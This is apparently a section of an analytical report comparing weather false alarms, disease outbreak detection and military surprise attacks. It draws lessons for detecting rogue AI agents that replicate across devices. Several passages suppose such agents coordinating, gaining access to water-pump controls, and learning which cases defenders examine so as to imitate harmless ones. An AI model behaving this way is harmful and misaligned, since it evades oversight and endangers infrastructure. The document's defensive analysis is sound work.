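People may understand a warning and still do nothing. Weather researchers call this the cry-wolf effect when earlier false alarms are the cause. The US National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) examines how people respond to these warnings. In the five years before that study, the false-alarm ratio, or the share of warnings that were false alarms, was 74%.

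The most troubling evidence is that tornadoes kill and injure more people where false alarms are more common. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, using a statistical model to allow for other differences between them. Where the false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, there were an estimated 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries. For tornadoes that would otherwise have killed 50 people, that means 6 to about 15 more deaths.

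They also considered whether the Weather Service could save lives by changing its warning threshold. Warning more readily would catch more tornadoes but also raise the false-alarm ratio, and they estimated that the benefit and the harm would roughly cancel out. Deaths would fall only if forecasts separated real tornadoes from harmless storms more accurately, which corresponds to a higher d′ in the previous section's model.

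Simmons and Sutter inferred from casualties whether people took shelter, and places with many false alarms may differ in some other way that their model left out. Trainor and colleagues measured behaviour more directly by asking households, within a month of a tornado warning, what they had done. Their result partly supports Simmons and Sutter, because the county's actual false-alarm ratio predicted whether people protected themselves.

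But a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict how often people thought false alarms happened, which is strange if false alarms change behaviour by teaching people to distrust warnings. Residents also disagreed widely about what a false alarm is. The Weather Service does not tell the public when a warning has proved false, so people form their own impressions. Someone who hears that a tornado hit the next town may regard the warning as correct, while the Weather Service records a false alarm. Residents may have picked up a habit of staying put from their neighbours without judging how accurate the warnings were. The ratio may also be a proxy for something else about a county, such as the kind of storms it gets.

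Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found even less support for the idea that false alarms lead people to ignore warnings. In the south-eastern United States, neither the actual false-alarm ratio nor the number of tornado warnings predicted whether people took protective action. Residents thought warnings were more accurate than they were. Those who believed false alarms were common were also more likely to take shelter, perhaps because people who worry about tornadoes pay more attention to all warnings, including false ones.

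*Crying Wolf* (Dow and Cutter, 1998) found a similar result for hurricanes. It surveyed coastal residents of the Carolinas after the 1996 season, when officials in South Carolina called for evacuations before Hurricanes Bertha and Fran, but both storms came ashore in North Carolina. It found little sign that the false alarms had made people less willing to leave. Residents judged the danger to their own household and consulted several sources, including television forecasts, so the official order was only part of their decision.

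These studies' results differ partly because they measured different things. Simmons and Sutter counted casualties, Trainor and colleagues asked about a recent response, and Lim and colleagues compared responses with both the actual false-alarm ratio and the ratio people perceived. The hazards also differ. People can follow a hurricane on a map for days, so they can see that the storm was real even if it turns away. A tornado warning gives people only minutes, so they have little time to check it and may rely more on habit.

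The evidence suggests that false alarms weaken responses to sudden threats, but by less than the fable of the boy who cried wolf implies. A rogue AI threat could develop slowly or suddenly. Strategic warning would give officials weeks to examine the evidence for themselves, as coastal residents do when a hurricane approaches. Tactical warning that agents were about to stop the pumps would give a night-shift operator only a few minutes, and the operator would have to rely on habits formed during earlier warnings.

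### When the incident was real but did little harm

Most reports of endemic rogue activity would be true, so the storm studies apply only in part. True reports about harmless agents would give people no reason to distrust the source, but repetition alone could still weaken their response through habituation. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) measured habituation by scanning computer users' brains and tracking their eyes as the same people viewed security warnings over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings declined with repetition and recovered only partly overnight. In a three-week field experiment, people also heeded warnings about phone apps' permission requests less as the weeks passed, but the decline was much slower when the warnings' appearance kept changing.

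An organisation that received the same notice about rogue agents every Monday would probably read it less carefully within months, even if it was accurate. Varying the design or sending fewer notices might slow this decline. But the messages studied were brief, and people had to deal with them while doing something else. A utility's security chief who discusses each notice with colleagues may habituate more slowly, or in a different way.

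Research on near misses comes closer to the situation of defenders facing real but minor incidents. A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but by luck did not. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley asked participants to judge the manager of a space mission that succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. The manager made the same decisions in each case. Participants rated the manager of the near miss about as favourably as the manager of the successful mission, and more favourably than the manager of the failed one.

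In another task, participants controlled an imaginary Mars rover and decided whether to drive on or wait when a dust storm threatened. Those who knew that earlier drives through such storms had ended well took more risks. Everyone had the same information about the chance of damage, so the earlier successes gave no new reason to expect safety, but they made the situation feel less dangerous.

Similarly, a utility that has removed forty rogue AI agents without any damage may postpone replacing its old control system. The utility would be partly right. Unlike the people with the rover, it has no reliable figure for the danger, and forty harmless agents are good evidence that the next one will be harmless too. But it would be wrong to judge the worst that could happen from these incidents, because a coordinated group of agents might behave quite differently.

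Only some minor incidents are near misses. An agent that had a password for the pumps but ran out of computing time before using it came close to causing a disaster, while one that could reach only a television's settings did not. Both might appear in the national statistics as one infected device with no damage. The pump incident should worry people more, but they will learn this only if an investigator looks at what the agent could have done and puts it in the report.

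A near miss can make people more or less cautious, depending on how they interpret it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) gave people hypothetical decisions about leaving home before a hurricane, taking a cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. People who saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that did not happen underestimated the danger and took fewer precautions. People took more precautions when details of the event, such as nearby damage that could as easily have struck them, made it look like a disaster that almost happened. The pattern held for people with different levels of experience with the hazard.

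Defenders could therefore influence whether constant low-level incidents dull people's judgement by how they report them. A report that staff removed an agent and no service was lost would tend to reassure readers. Adding that the agent had held the pump password for nine days, and that only a billing error had stopped it, would help them see how close the incident came to causing harm. Including such details would be inexpensive, and would work best where years of practice had made investigators good at reconstructing what an agent had been able to reach.

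Describing incidents as narrow escapes would also lose its effect if defenders did it too often. People in the experiments considered a few near misses in a short session, whereas constant rogue AI activity could produce new ones every week for years. If every notice described a narrow escape, utilities would receive a steady stream of alarming stories in which nothing happened, and would probably get used to them again. Defenders would have to reserve that description for the few incidents that deserved it, so they would need to tell dangerous cases from harmless ones before writing the report.

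## Disease surveillance: when familiar illnesses revealed a new outbreak and when they hid it

Doctors also have to pick out a rare danger from many real but mostly minor cases. Most winter coughs are colds or influenza, and most fevers in a West African clinic have a familiar cause such as malaria, but every few years one of them is the first sign of an epidemic. Many of the clinics, laboratories and staff that will see a new disease first are funded to deal with endemic ones. But doctors can also easily attribute the new disease's symptoms to an endemic disease they already know. Public health is therefore the closest test we have of whether a system built for common events detects a rare one.

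### Two viruses that influenza testing found

In late March 2009, a nine-year-old girl and a ten-year-old boy in neighbouring counties of southern California fell ill with what looked like ordinary influenza. Both recovered. Their doctors took swabs because the boy's clinic was trying out a new test device and the girl's belonged to an influenza surveillance project, according to *Swine Influenza A (H1N1) Infection in Two Children* (2009), a report from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The device found influenza A in the boy's swab, but none of the human subtypes it could recognise. Staff followed protocol and sent the swab to a better laboratory. It eventually reached CDC, which identified a swine influenza virus on 14 April. Three days later CDC found the same virus in the girl's swab, and on 21 April it published a warning.

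CDC knew that the cases were unusual because it could compare them with 12 earlier ones, none of which had led to an epidemic. Those 12 people with swine influenza had been reported to CDC between December 2005 and January 2009, and 11 of them had touched or been near pigs. The two children had not, which suggested that the virus was passing between people.

Mexico already had much larger outbreaks of the same virus, which had begun by late February. Its health ministry received weekly reports from nearly all of the country's 19,000 or so hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices. But a rise in coughs and fevers at the end of winter looked like seasonal influenza, and many patients did have a common strain. Officials became suspicious partly because severe pneumonia was killing healthy adults between 20 and 40. The national laboratory also had samples of influenza A that it could not subtype.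 On 17 April its director asked a Canadian laboratory for help, and six days later laboratories in Canada and the United States identified the virus.

In *Did Advances in Global Surveillance and Notification Systems Make a Difference*, Zhang, Lopez-Gatell and colleagues (2013) reconstructed these events and concluded that the California cases were detected only because of the research. They estimate that a global alert could have come about a week earlier at best, which would not have stopped the virus from spreading around the world. Some of the delay came from poor information sharing. On a 16 April conference call with Mexican and Canadian officials, American officials did not mention the new virus that CDC had just found.

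Influenza research helped again in 2020. Since autumn 2018, the Seattle Flu Study had been collecting nasal swabs from hospitals, clinics, street kiosks and homes around the city and testing them for up to 26 pathogens, according to *Impacts of human mobility on the citywide transmission dynamics*. In January and February 2020, official testing for the new coronavirus focused on travellers. The study had thousands of swabs from people who had not been abroad, but its laboratory lacked the certification that US rules require for tests on patients, and health officials would not approve its use for coronavirus testing. The researchers began testing anyway in late February. On 28 February they found the virus in a swab taken four days earlier, and *Cryptic transmission of SARS-CoV-2 in Washington State* estimates from genetic evidence that it had by then been spreading locally for four to six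 weeks.

The regulatory obstacles probably caused a shorter delay than that figure suggests. *Evidence for Limited Early Spread of COVID-19 Within the United States* reports that the researchers later tested 5,270 swabs from 1 January to 20 February and found no coronavirus. The earliest positive swab dated from 21 February, so prompt testing of the same swabs would have revealed the outbreak about a week sooner. A week's delay still mattered, because the share of positive swabs rose from 0.6% in the week of 21 February to 1.6% in the next.

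In both 2009 and 2020, American systems that count patients by their symptoms raised no alert, because the early cases were too few to stand out from seasonal influenza. *Public Health Response to the Initiation and Spread of Pandemic COVID-19* notes that this happened even in Seattle. In March 2020, officials in Santa Clara County, California, tested patients with respiratory symptoms at four urgent care centres. Influenza accounted for 23% of the illnesses, and 11% of the patients without influenza had the coronavirus, which symptom counts alone could not have shown.

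### Ebola in Guinea, Nigeria and Congo

Ebola is a severe disease that spreads through body fluids, and its early symptoms resemble those of malaria and several other common illnesses. Since 2013 it has appeared in three countries whose health systems had very different amounts of experience with it.

The West African epidemic began in a village in Guinea's remote south-eastern forest, where a small boy fell ill around 26 December 2013. Bausch and Schwarz (2014), in *Outbreak of Ebola Virus Disease in Guinea*, note that nobody had seen an Ebola virus in the country before. On 24 January the head of the village health post reported five cases of severe, rapidly fatal diarrhoea. According to *Understanding Ebola*, local officials decided that the symptoms matched cholera, which is endemic there, and bacteria in patients' samples seemed to confirm it. In March, investigators from the World Health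 Organization (WHO) suspected Lassa fever, another endemic disease. Dixon and Schafer (2014), in *Ebola Viral Disease Outbreak*, record that the health ministry reported the outbreak on 21 March, with 49 people ill, and that a laboratory in France found Ebola in samples from 15 of 20 patients.

That was twelve weeks after the first case and eight weeks after the first report. The health post had noticed the deaths and reported them. The failure came later, in triage and interpretation, partly because a laboratory result showing bacteria gave officials a reason to stop looking. The epidemic had killed 11,325 people by the time it ended in 2016, according to *Epidemiology of Ebolaviruses from an Etiological Perspective*.

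Nigeria did much better when a sick traveller from Liberia landed in Lagos on 20 July 2014. He denied any contact with Ebola, and the hospital first treated him for malaria. Two days later, the treatment was not working and his doctors knew he had come from a country with an Ebola epidemic, so they sent samples to a university laboratory. Its staff had never diagnosed Ebola, but Lassa fever is endemic in Nigeria, and years of testing for it had given them the equipment and safety procedures they needed (Salu, James and colleagues, 2016, *Biosafety level-2 laboratory diagnosis of Zaire Ebola virus disease imported from Liberia*). They also had chemicals in stock that could detect the whole virus family that includes Ebola. The diagnosis came on 23 July.

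The government then put the deputy head of its polio emergency centre in charge of a new Ebola centre and moved polio staff there with him. *Ebola Virus Disease Outbreak* (Shuaib, Gunnala and colleagues, 2014) describes how more than 150 people traced the patients' contacts, following 894 of them and making about 18,500 visits to check for symptoms. They recorded the results on mobile phones, a method the polio programme had used to track its vaccination teams. Twenty people fell ill and eight died in the outbreak, which began in a city of 21 million.

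Vaz, Mkanda and colleagues (2016), in *The Role of the Polio Program Infrastructure in Response to Ebola*, credit much of this success to the polio programme. Most of them worked for WHO, which helped run both programmes, so they had reason to think well of it, but the small number of cases supports them. This is the optimists' best example of staff moving from a routine threat to a new one. However, the polio workers joined after the diagnosis, so they helped with the response but not with detection. The doctors suspected Ebola partly because the epidemic was already in the news, a warning nobody in Guinea had in January.

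The Democratic Republic of the Congo has more experience with Ebola than any other country. Its sixteenth outbreak ended on 1 December 2025, and its seventeenth probably began about two months later. The machine that Congo relies on for Ebola surveillance could detect only the Zaire species, which has caused most outbreaks, but patients in the new outbreak had the rarer Bundibugyo species. The first samples tested on the machine were negative on 30 April 2026, the head of the national laboratory told Michigan Public (2026). More negative results followed, and WHO (2026) reports that a provincial laboratory found no Ebola virus in 20 samples. The national laboratory in Kinshasa, more than 600 miles away, found the virus on 14 May with a broader test.

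*Known pathogen, unprepared system* points out that the first test worked as designed, but it was designed for a different species. This problem was already known. When Bundibugyo first appeared, in Uganda in 2007, tests for specific viruses missed it and broader tests found it, according to *Whole-Genome Sequencing for High-Consequence Emerging RNA Viruses*.

Doctors had missed the disease before the machine failed to detect it. Genetic sequencing dates the start of the outbreak to February, and a WHO official told AP (2026) that doctors had wrongly attributed some early cases to malaria and typhoid. A series of deaths had frightened residents of one mining area since 30 March, according to a Red Cross report cited in allAfrica's *Congo's Ebola Epidemic May Have Gone Undetected for Months* (2026), though nobody has confirmed that Ebola caused the deaths. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo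 virus* (2026) reports 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths by 2 December.

Congo's experience with Ebola seriously challenges the view that practice sharpens warning. Repeated outbreaks had given the country experts, laboratories and a fast test, but the test was suited to the kind of Ebola the country usually had. If people trust a test and take a negative result to mean they have ruled the disease out, they can discover it later than they would have without the test.

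### Zika and "weak dengue"

In Brazil, familiar illnesses first hid a new virus and then helped doctors find it. Dengue, a mosquito-borne fever, had been endemic for decades when Zika arrived, and the two cause similar symptoms. But Brazil was also expecting chikungunya, a third mosquito-borne disease, and had trained doctors for at least two years to distinguish it from dengue. Some of these doctors set up a WhatsApp group to share cases. According to *Zika mosquito vectors*, they began to notice patients with a low fever and a strong rash, which some called "weak dengue", and they prompted epidemiologists to consider another virus. Researchers detected Zika in April or May 2015.

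A clinic in Rio de Janeiro had been recording unusual dengue cases since 2007 and saw an increase in rashes in January 2015. Over the next six months, its doctors suspected Zika in 364 patients. *Zika Virus Outbreak in Rio de Janeiro, Brazil* reports that laboratory tests confirmed it in 119 of the 262 who were tested. Even trained doctors looking for Zika could not reliably recognise it from symptoms, though the tests may also have missed some cases.

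Researchers identified the virus before they knew how dangerous it was. Until 2013, doctors had considered Zika a mild infection. Researchers did not suggest until October 2015 that infection during pregnancy was linked to microcephaly, in which babies are born with abnormally small heads. *Zika virus displacement by a chikungunya outbreak in Recife, Brazil* cites estimates of between 500,000 and 1.5 million Zika cases in Brazil that year. Researchers had no test to show which mothers had caught the virus in the past, and rumours blamed vaccines and a chemical in drinking water. Investigators of rogue AI could likewise underestimate a replicator that they had already identified and classified as a nuisance, if its harm came months later and in a different place.

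### What separated quick discoveries from slow ones

| Outbreak | Could an available test tell it from familiar illnesses? | Did anyone send unexplained samples on? | Was the system funded where the outbreak appeared? | Time to identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1, California | Yes | Yes, under a protocol | Yes, mainly for research | About two weeks from the first illness |
| COVID-19, Seattle | Yes, but without approval | The study tested its own swabs | Yes, for research | Four to six weeks of local spread |
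| Ebola, Nigeria | Yes | Yes, after two days | Yes, through work on Lassa fever and polio | Three days from arrival |
| Ebola, Guinea | Not locally | Only in March | Very little | Twelve weeks |
| Zika, Brazil | Not in ordinary clinics | Yes, once doctors saw a pattern | In some cities | At least three months |
| Ebola, Congo | Only the usual species | Yes, after negative results | Partly | About three months from the probable start |

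These six cases are famous and not a representative sample. A study of 281 outbreaks, which Zhang and colleagues cite, found that the median time from start to discovery fell from 29.5 days in 1996 to 13.5 days in 2009. This supports the optimists, although Zhang and colleagues think the time fell mainly because internet-based reporting spread. The study also did not cover the harder problem of recognising that outbreaks in different places have the same cause.

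The quickest discoveries depended on tests that could reveal something unexpected. In California, the device could show that a sample contained influenza A but matched no human subtype on its list, which marked it as unusual. The Congolese machine could detect only the Zaire species of Ebola, so a patient with the Bundibugyo species tested negative, just as a patient without Ebola would. The laboratory in Lagos had older methods and no experience of Ebola, but its test covered the whole virus family.

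A broad test also makes it practical to send unexplained cases to experts. American laboratories tested 4,219 respiratory samples in the week ending 25 April 2009, and about 325 contained influenza. State laboratories had so few influenza A samples they could not subtype that CDC could ask for all of them. If it had asked for a sample from every patient with a cough, it would have received far more than it could examine.

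But this rule would not have helped in Guinea, where officials thought they had explained the illness. Nigerian doctors reconsidered their first diagnosis because the malaria treatment failed. A surveillance system needs some way to reopen cases that seem settled. Doctors already have one, because they can see when a patient fails to recover.

The effect of money is harder to isolate. *The cost of blind spots* argues that the closure of the US Agency for International Development in 2025 weakened the detection of outbreaks, citing Congo as an example. The State Department told Michigan Public that the changes had not harmed its ability to respond to Ebola. More money might have moved samples to Kinshasa faster or trained doctors to suspect Ebola sooner, but the local testing machine would still have missed Bundibugyo.

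Guinea offers some evidence that local capacity helps. After the epidemic, regional laboratories received equipment to detect Ebola and similar diseases, and local teams trained to investigate outbreaks. When Ebola returned to the same region in 2021, it caused 23 cases and 12 deaths before it ended, according to ECDC's *Ebola virus disease outbreak in Guinea 2021 (Zaire virus)*. A vaccine existed by then, so the laboratories and teams were only part of the reason the outbreak stayed small. This capacity was also built in response to a catastrophe, much as the first computer emergency response team was created in response to the Morris worm.

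### What could serve as a laboratory test for rogue AI?

Investigators who capture a rogue agent can compare its weights with those of known models, much as a laboratory subtypes a virus. A scanner that searched only for known replicators would repeat the Congolese mistake by returning a negative result for a new agent. A better scanner would first check whether a machine was running any unauthorised model, then try to match that model to a known family. Defenders could send every unmatched model to a national centre.

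Testing a model's weights would help defenders find new kinds of agent, but it might not help them find a coordinated threat. A virus's genes largely determine what it does to a patient, whereas an AI agent's purpose also depends on its instructions and notes. Two television boxes could hold identical copies of an open-weight model, one wasting electricity and the other collecting the maintenance schedules of water utilities. Even a perfect test of the weights would give the same result for both, so defenders may have no equivalent of a laboratory test for the threat that matters most.

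Defenders would then have to rely on clues like those epidemiologists use before a test exists. CDC worried about two mild cases because neither child had been near pigs, and a national centre could worry about an agent that nobody could trace to a known escape or theft. Mexican officials noticed that the deaths were among unusual groups of people, and analysts could look for an unusual set of victims, such as twelve water utilities. Endemic activity would improve both methods by giving defenders a good record of where ordinary agents come from and which machines they usually enter. But these clues identify suspicious cases without confirming them, so an official who wanted to wait could usually find a reason to.

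Without a test, defenders would also struggle to limit what they sent to the national centre. The computing centre in Illinois had 3.4 million unexplained alerts, far more than any expert laboratory could examine. Defenders could forward only the cases where the usual remedy failed, such as an agent that came back after technicians had wiped the machine. The doctors in Lagos similarly reconsidered when malaria treatment failed.

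Defenders could also examine a random sample of cases that seemed routine, to catch mistakes like the cholera diagnosis in Guinea. This would work best against a large campaign. If the national centre fully examined one routine case in a hundred, it would have about a 10% chance of examining at least one trace of a coordinated group that had left ten, and a 99% chance if the group had left 500. The examiners would still have to recognise what they had found.

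Defenders against rogue AI could face the same difficulty as the Seattle researchers. Antivirus companies and internet providers might hold evidence of a coordinated group of AIs on their customers' machines but lack permission to use it to look for one. Regular incidents would give governments time to settle such rules in advance, although the rules in Seattle were still unsettled when they were needed, more than a year after the Seattle Flu Study began.

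Nigeria's experience is the most encouraging for the last step of warning, which is acting on it. Teams that routinely removed ordinary replicators would know how to trace connections between machines and persuade reluctant owners to cooperate. With a clear leader, they could switch to a serious threat within days. But Nigeria borrowed 25 polio workers from states without Ebola. Rogue agents could spread through every region at once, and teams already struggling with the routine load would have nobody to lend.

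A pathogen also does not disguise itself on purpose. Ebola happens to resemble malaria, and its symptoms did not change when Nigerian doctors became suspicious. Rogue agents might learn which cases defenders examine closely and imitate the others, so the record of disease surveillance probably makes warning of a serious AI threat look easier than it would be.

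## Surprise attacks that followed long periods of alarm

Unlike a virus, a general planning an attack knows that the other side is watching and can exploit this. He can hide his preparations among routine movements, or repeat an alarming exercise every year until nobody reacts. Historians often study surprise attacks because the victims had usually received warnings, sometimes for years, as they had before Pearl Harbor and two attacks on Israel. By contrast, American officials correctly judged the warning signs before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, even though an earlier alarm had come to nothing.

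### Pearl Harbor: too much noise or too few signals?

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), about the Japanese attack on the American fleet in Hawaii on 7 December 1941, is the classic account of how warnings get lost. American codebreakers were reading secret Japanese messages, and Wohlstetter thought the United States had never had such a complete intelligence picture of an enemy. In her account, noise, much of it from the war in Europe, hid the signals of the attack. The CIA's *Book review of Pearl Harbor* quotes her conclusion that the United States failed to anticipate the attack because of "a plethora of irrelevant" materials, not a lack of relevant ones.

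Volume was only part of the problem. The few officials who saw the decoded messages saw them only briefly, and each assumed that the others would draw the same conclusions. Analysts expected Japan to attack British or Dutch territory in Asia, and they most readily noticed evidence that fit this expectation. American forces had also already gone on alert in June, July and October 1941.

The Japanese also added noise. On 27 November the US Navy warned its commanders that Japan might make a "sudden aggressive move in any direction" (Copple, 2024, *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*). Three days later, Japanese forces changed their radio call signs. The attacking fleet then crossed the Pacific in radio silence while stations in Japan sent false messages to confuse anyone tracking its aircraft carriers. A naval intelligence officer in Hawaii, who had stopped hearing the carriers' radio signals,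 assumed that they were still in Japanese waters. At 7:02 on the morning of the attack, about an hour before the first bombs fell, radar operators reported a group of aircraft approaching. The officer on duty took them for American bombers due from the mainland and told the operators to disregard them.

In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, Dahl (2013), a former naval intelligence officer, disputes the idea that the Americans could have found the answer in the intelligence they had before Pearl Harbor. Herman Reinhold, reviewing the book in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, takes Dahl to argue that preventing a surprise attack requires precise intelligence about it, and that the Americans had too little. Jamie Sculerati, reviewing it for the same journal, thinks Dahl puts more of the blame on commanders who would not listen. Both reviewers stress his comparison with the Battle of Midway six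 months later, when American intelligence had specific information about the Japanese plan and commanders believed it.

The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Wohlstetter conceded that none of the last-minute estimates listed Pearl Harbor as a target and that nobody knew the date or hour. The Americans had good strategic warning that Japan was about to go to war but very little tactical warning of where. With less noise, analysts could have studied their messages more carefully, but they still could not have found a target list, because nobody had intercepted one. Similarly, when defenders against rogue AI complain of too many incidents, the real problem may be that they lack the sensor that would show the threat.

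### October 1973: exercises as camouflage

Egypt created its own noise, whereas Japan mostly hid in noise that already existed. After Israel captured the Sinai peninsula in 1967, the Egyptian and Israeli armies faced each other across the Suez Canal. Copple describes how, from the late 1960s, Egypt simulated an invasion beside the canal every year. The exercise was meant to make Israeli analysts expect a yearly surge of troops and stop responding to it. This is deliberate conditioning, in which an attacker repeats a warning sign harmlessly until defenders ignore it. Habituation can also happen without anyone intending it.

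About a week before the war, Egypt announced that it was mobilising four divisions of reservists for that year's exercise. On 4 October it publicly announced that it had released 20,000 of them. On 6 October Egypt and Syria attacked. Israel's defence depended on reservists, and its plans assumed at least 48 hours of clear warning to call them up. Its senior commanders realised only on 5 October that this was not an exercise, and they ordered a partial call-up on the morning of the attack.

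Israel had also been through a false alarm that year. In the spring, reports of a coming attack led it to put its forces on alert at considerable expense, but no attack came. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, had judged war unlikely and appeared to have been right. By autumn, another alert would have been harder to propose, and Zeira, the official least inclined to propose one, had gained authority.

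The Agranat Commission (1974), which the Israeli government appointed six weeks after the war began, became known for a different explanation. It blamed a fixed belief, which Israelis call "the concept", that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could strike deep inside Israel and enough Scud missiles to deter a counterattack. Zeira therefore watched Egyptian airfields and thought the air force could not be ready before the winter. The Egyptians agreed that their air force was too weak, so they had planned to begin the war by sending ground troops across the canal. Shlaim (1976), in *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates*, traces the error further back, to confidence that the borders Israel had held since 1967 were too secure for anyone to attack. As a result, Israel was unprepared for how and where the attack came, as well as when.

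The belief also affected how dissenters were treated. Keinon's *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* reports, from the commission's declassified records, that an intelligence officer was reprimanded for warning that Syria would attack. By 5 October, five of the six senior analysts covering Egypt and Syria thought war was certain or highly likely, but the political and military leaders who relied on their directorate did not know this.

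Later writers have questioned the commission's account. *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War*, in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, attributes the wrong decision to the political leaders. It also describes their dilemma, since false alarms could be unbearable for a country that relied on reservists and complacency disastrous.

The surprise in October 1973 depended on both false alarms and fixed belief, though they are usually presented as rival explanations. If Zeira had expected Egypt to attack, he would have suspected that the exercise was a cover. If Egypt had massed its army only once, that October, his belief that it would not attack would have been harder to sustain. The yearly exercises supplied a harmless explanation for every sign that contradicted the belief. Most of the analysts had concluded by the last day that war was coming, so the evidence does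 not suggest that they had simply grown numb. The harm from repeated alarms was among their superiors, who had to decide whether to pay for another mobilisation. Studies of tornado and hurricane warnings found that false alarms have modest effects on the public, but an adversary, unlike a storm, can create false alarms deliberately.

### 7 October 2023: the plan that sounded imaginary

Fifty years and a day later, Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza, broke through the border fence. Its attackers killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostages, according to Michigan Public (2025). The attack followed years of smaller incidents, in which Israel fought several limited conflicts in Gaza, rockets periodically crossed the border, and crowds protested at the fence.

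Israel had Hamas's plan for the October 2023 attack more than a year in advance. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) describes a 40-page document that the army code-named Jericho Wall. It laid out a plan for Hamas to strike on a sabbath or Jewish holiday, use drones to disable cameras and communications, and then attack bases and villages. Senior officers were briefed on it in May and July 2022 but considered Hamas incapable of carrying it out. Shin Bet, the domestic security agency, says it had learned of such a plan by 2018 but had not thought it realistic. Yet military intelligence did not know of the plan in May 2021, when Hamas considered carrying it out, according to army findings reported by DW. If both accounts are right, Shin Bet had not shared what it knew with military intelligence.

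Young female soldiers who watched the border fence through cameras also reported seeing men dig holes and plant explosives beside it, and Hamas held drills to practise storming bases and taking hostages. A review committee later accepted that these observers had identified signs of enemy activity well before the war, Israel National News reports. In July 2023 a sergeant in the army's signals intelligence unit found that a recent drill closely matched Jericho Wall. She warned her superiors several times that the plan no longer existed only on paper, but a lieutenant colonel replied, "It sounds imaginary to me."

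As in 1973, Israeli leaders' beliefs about their enemy made the exercises look harmless. They thought Hamas preferred governing Gaza to fighting, so they took its drills to be aspirational or for show. Hamas encouraged this belief by staying out of several rounds of fighting between Israel and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, and reportedly even by giving Israel information about that group. In September 2023 protesters clashed with soldiers at the fence, Israel sent reinforcements, and the protests ended about a week before the attack. Some analysts suspect that Hamas arranged both the unrest and the calm that followed, but nobody has established this.

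According to one report, Hamas may have planned its attack for Passover in spring 2023 and called it off after noticing changes in how Israeli forces were deployed. If so, the warning had worked, but the army regarded it as a mistake because nothing happened. Intelligence scholars call this the warning paradox. An organisation that judges its analysts by how many of their warnings come true will penalise them for warnings that prevent attacks.

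On the night of 6 October, many phones in Gaza switched to Israeli SIM cards, as had happened during earlier Hamas exercises. Commanders met in the early hours but did not put ground forces on alert, partly for fear that Hamas would notice. According to i24NEWS, a military review panel later concluded that the night's intelligence, properly analysed, could have produced a clear warning. *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* (Zitun) reports that the army judged the surprise more severe than the one in 1973.

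A better decision that night would have saved lives, but there were few troops to send. Hanauer and Connell count 35 battalions in the West Bank and three at the Gaza border. Constant minor violence had helped cause this imbalance. Small attacks on settlers in the West Bank required soldiers on the spot, and the settlers had political influence, whereas Israel's anti-missile system could deal with rockets from Gaza. According to War on the Rocks, intelligence officers never gave Jericho Wall to the relevant military planners, so the southern command apparently did not rebuild its defences to counter it.

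*Early Warning Revisited*, by the former Israeli intelligence officer Shapira (2025), mainly blames intelligence for not providing early warning. Hanauer and Connell blame political and military leaders, who disregarded connections that junior analysts had made. The record supports Hanauer and Connell more on the plan itself, because the sergeant's interpretation was correct and reached officers who could have acted. Shapira's view fits the timing better, because Israel knew a great deal about Hamas's tunnels and rocket launchers, which it needed for air strikes, but much less about what Hamas's leaders intended. Years of routine conflict had produced excellent target lists, much as years of malware gave the American government a large library of known attacks.

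### Ukraine: why the second build-up looked different

In spring 2021 Russia moved large numbers of troops to Ukraine's borders and into occupied Crimea, and said they were there for training. American intelligence suggested that President Putin might use a speech on 21 April to make the case for military action. According to Taipei Times (2026), President Biden was so alarmed that he called Putin, asked him to reduce tensions and offered a summit. Putin did not attack, and some of the troops went home.

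After the troops returned that autumn, American officials told European allies in November that Russia had plans to invade. They could easily have repeated Israel's mistake of 1973, since they had already sounded an alarm within the year and the Russians had a harmless explanation ready.

The first build-up made the second easier to interpret. The Intercept (2022) reported that intelligence officers kept watching after the spring and saw that some soldiers and equipment had stayed near the border, which would allow a faster mobilisation later. They therefore never dismissed the build-up as a false alarm. The spring also gave them a recent baseline for comparison. In December an American official said that Russia's plans involved an estimated 175,000 personnel, twice the scale of the spring. A European intelligence official told New Lines that the units arriving near Ukraine were "all out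 of pattern".

Analysts also looked for preparations that a bluff would not require. War on the Rocks explains that troops and equipment are fairly easy to detect but intent is not, so analysts have to look for steps an adversary would take only if it meant to invade. Pentagon analysts thought the autumn deployment was much larger and more expensive than a bluff needed to be. Munitions, food and other supplies were piling up at Russian camps, according to an account on Energy Bulletin. Copple adds that the Russians were setting up field hospitals near the border by 19 February, five days before the invasion.

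The Americans also had information about Russia's plan itself. Stars and Stripes (2022) reported that the maps they showed allies in November marked where Russia would place its artillery and its ground, air and naval forces. It is hard to say how much they would have learned from patiently comparing the two build-ups without this information. Neither the Americans in 1941 nor most Israeli leaders in 2023 had seen such information about the attacker's plan.

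The warning did not persuade everyone. France and Germany did not believe Putin was serious. A Ukrainian official told reporters that Kyiv became convinced only about two weeks before the invasion, according to Arab News' *US intel predicted Russia's invasion plans. Did it matter?* In public, the Ukrainian government played down the danger to protect the economy and avoid panic, and it called up reservists only the day before the attack. Its calm statements are therefore poor evidence of what it privately believed, but they show again that acting on a warning can do enough harm to make even a threatened government wait.

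Although the warning was correct, Western governments misjudged Russia's capability and Ukraine's ability to resist, as Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner (2024) point out in *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021*. American officials did not know until the end whether Putin would order the invasion. They used the months of uncertainty to prepare sanctions and persuade allies. If Putin had backed down again, many people would have remembered the episode as a second false alarm.

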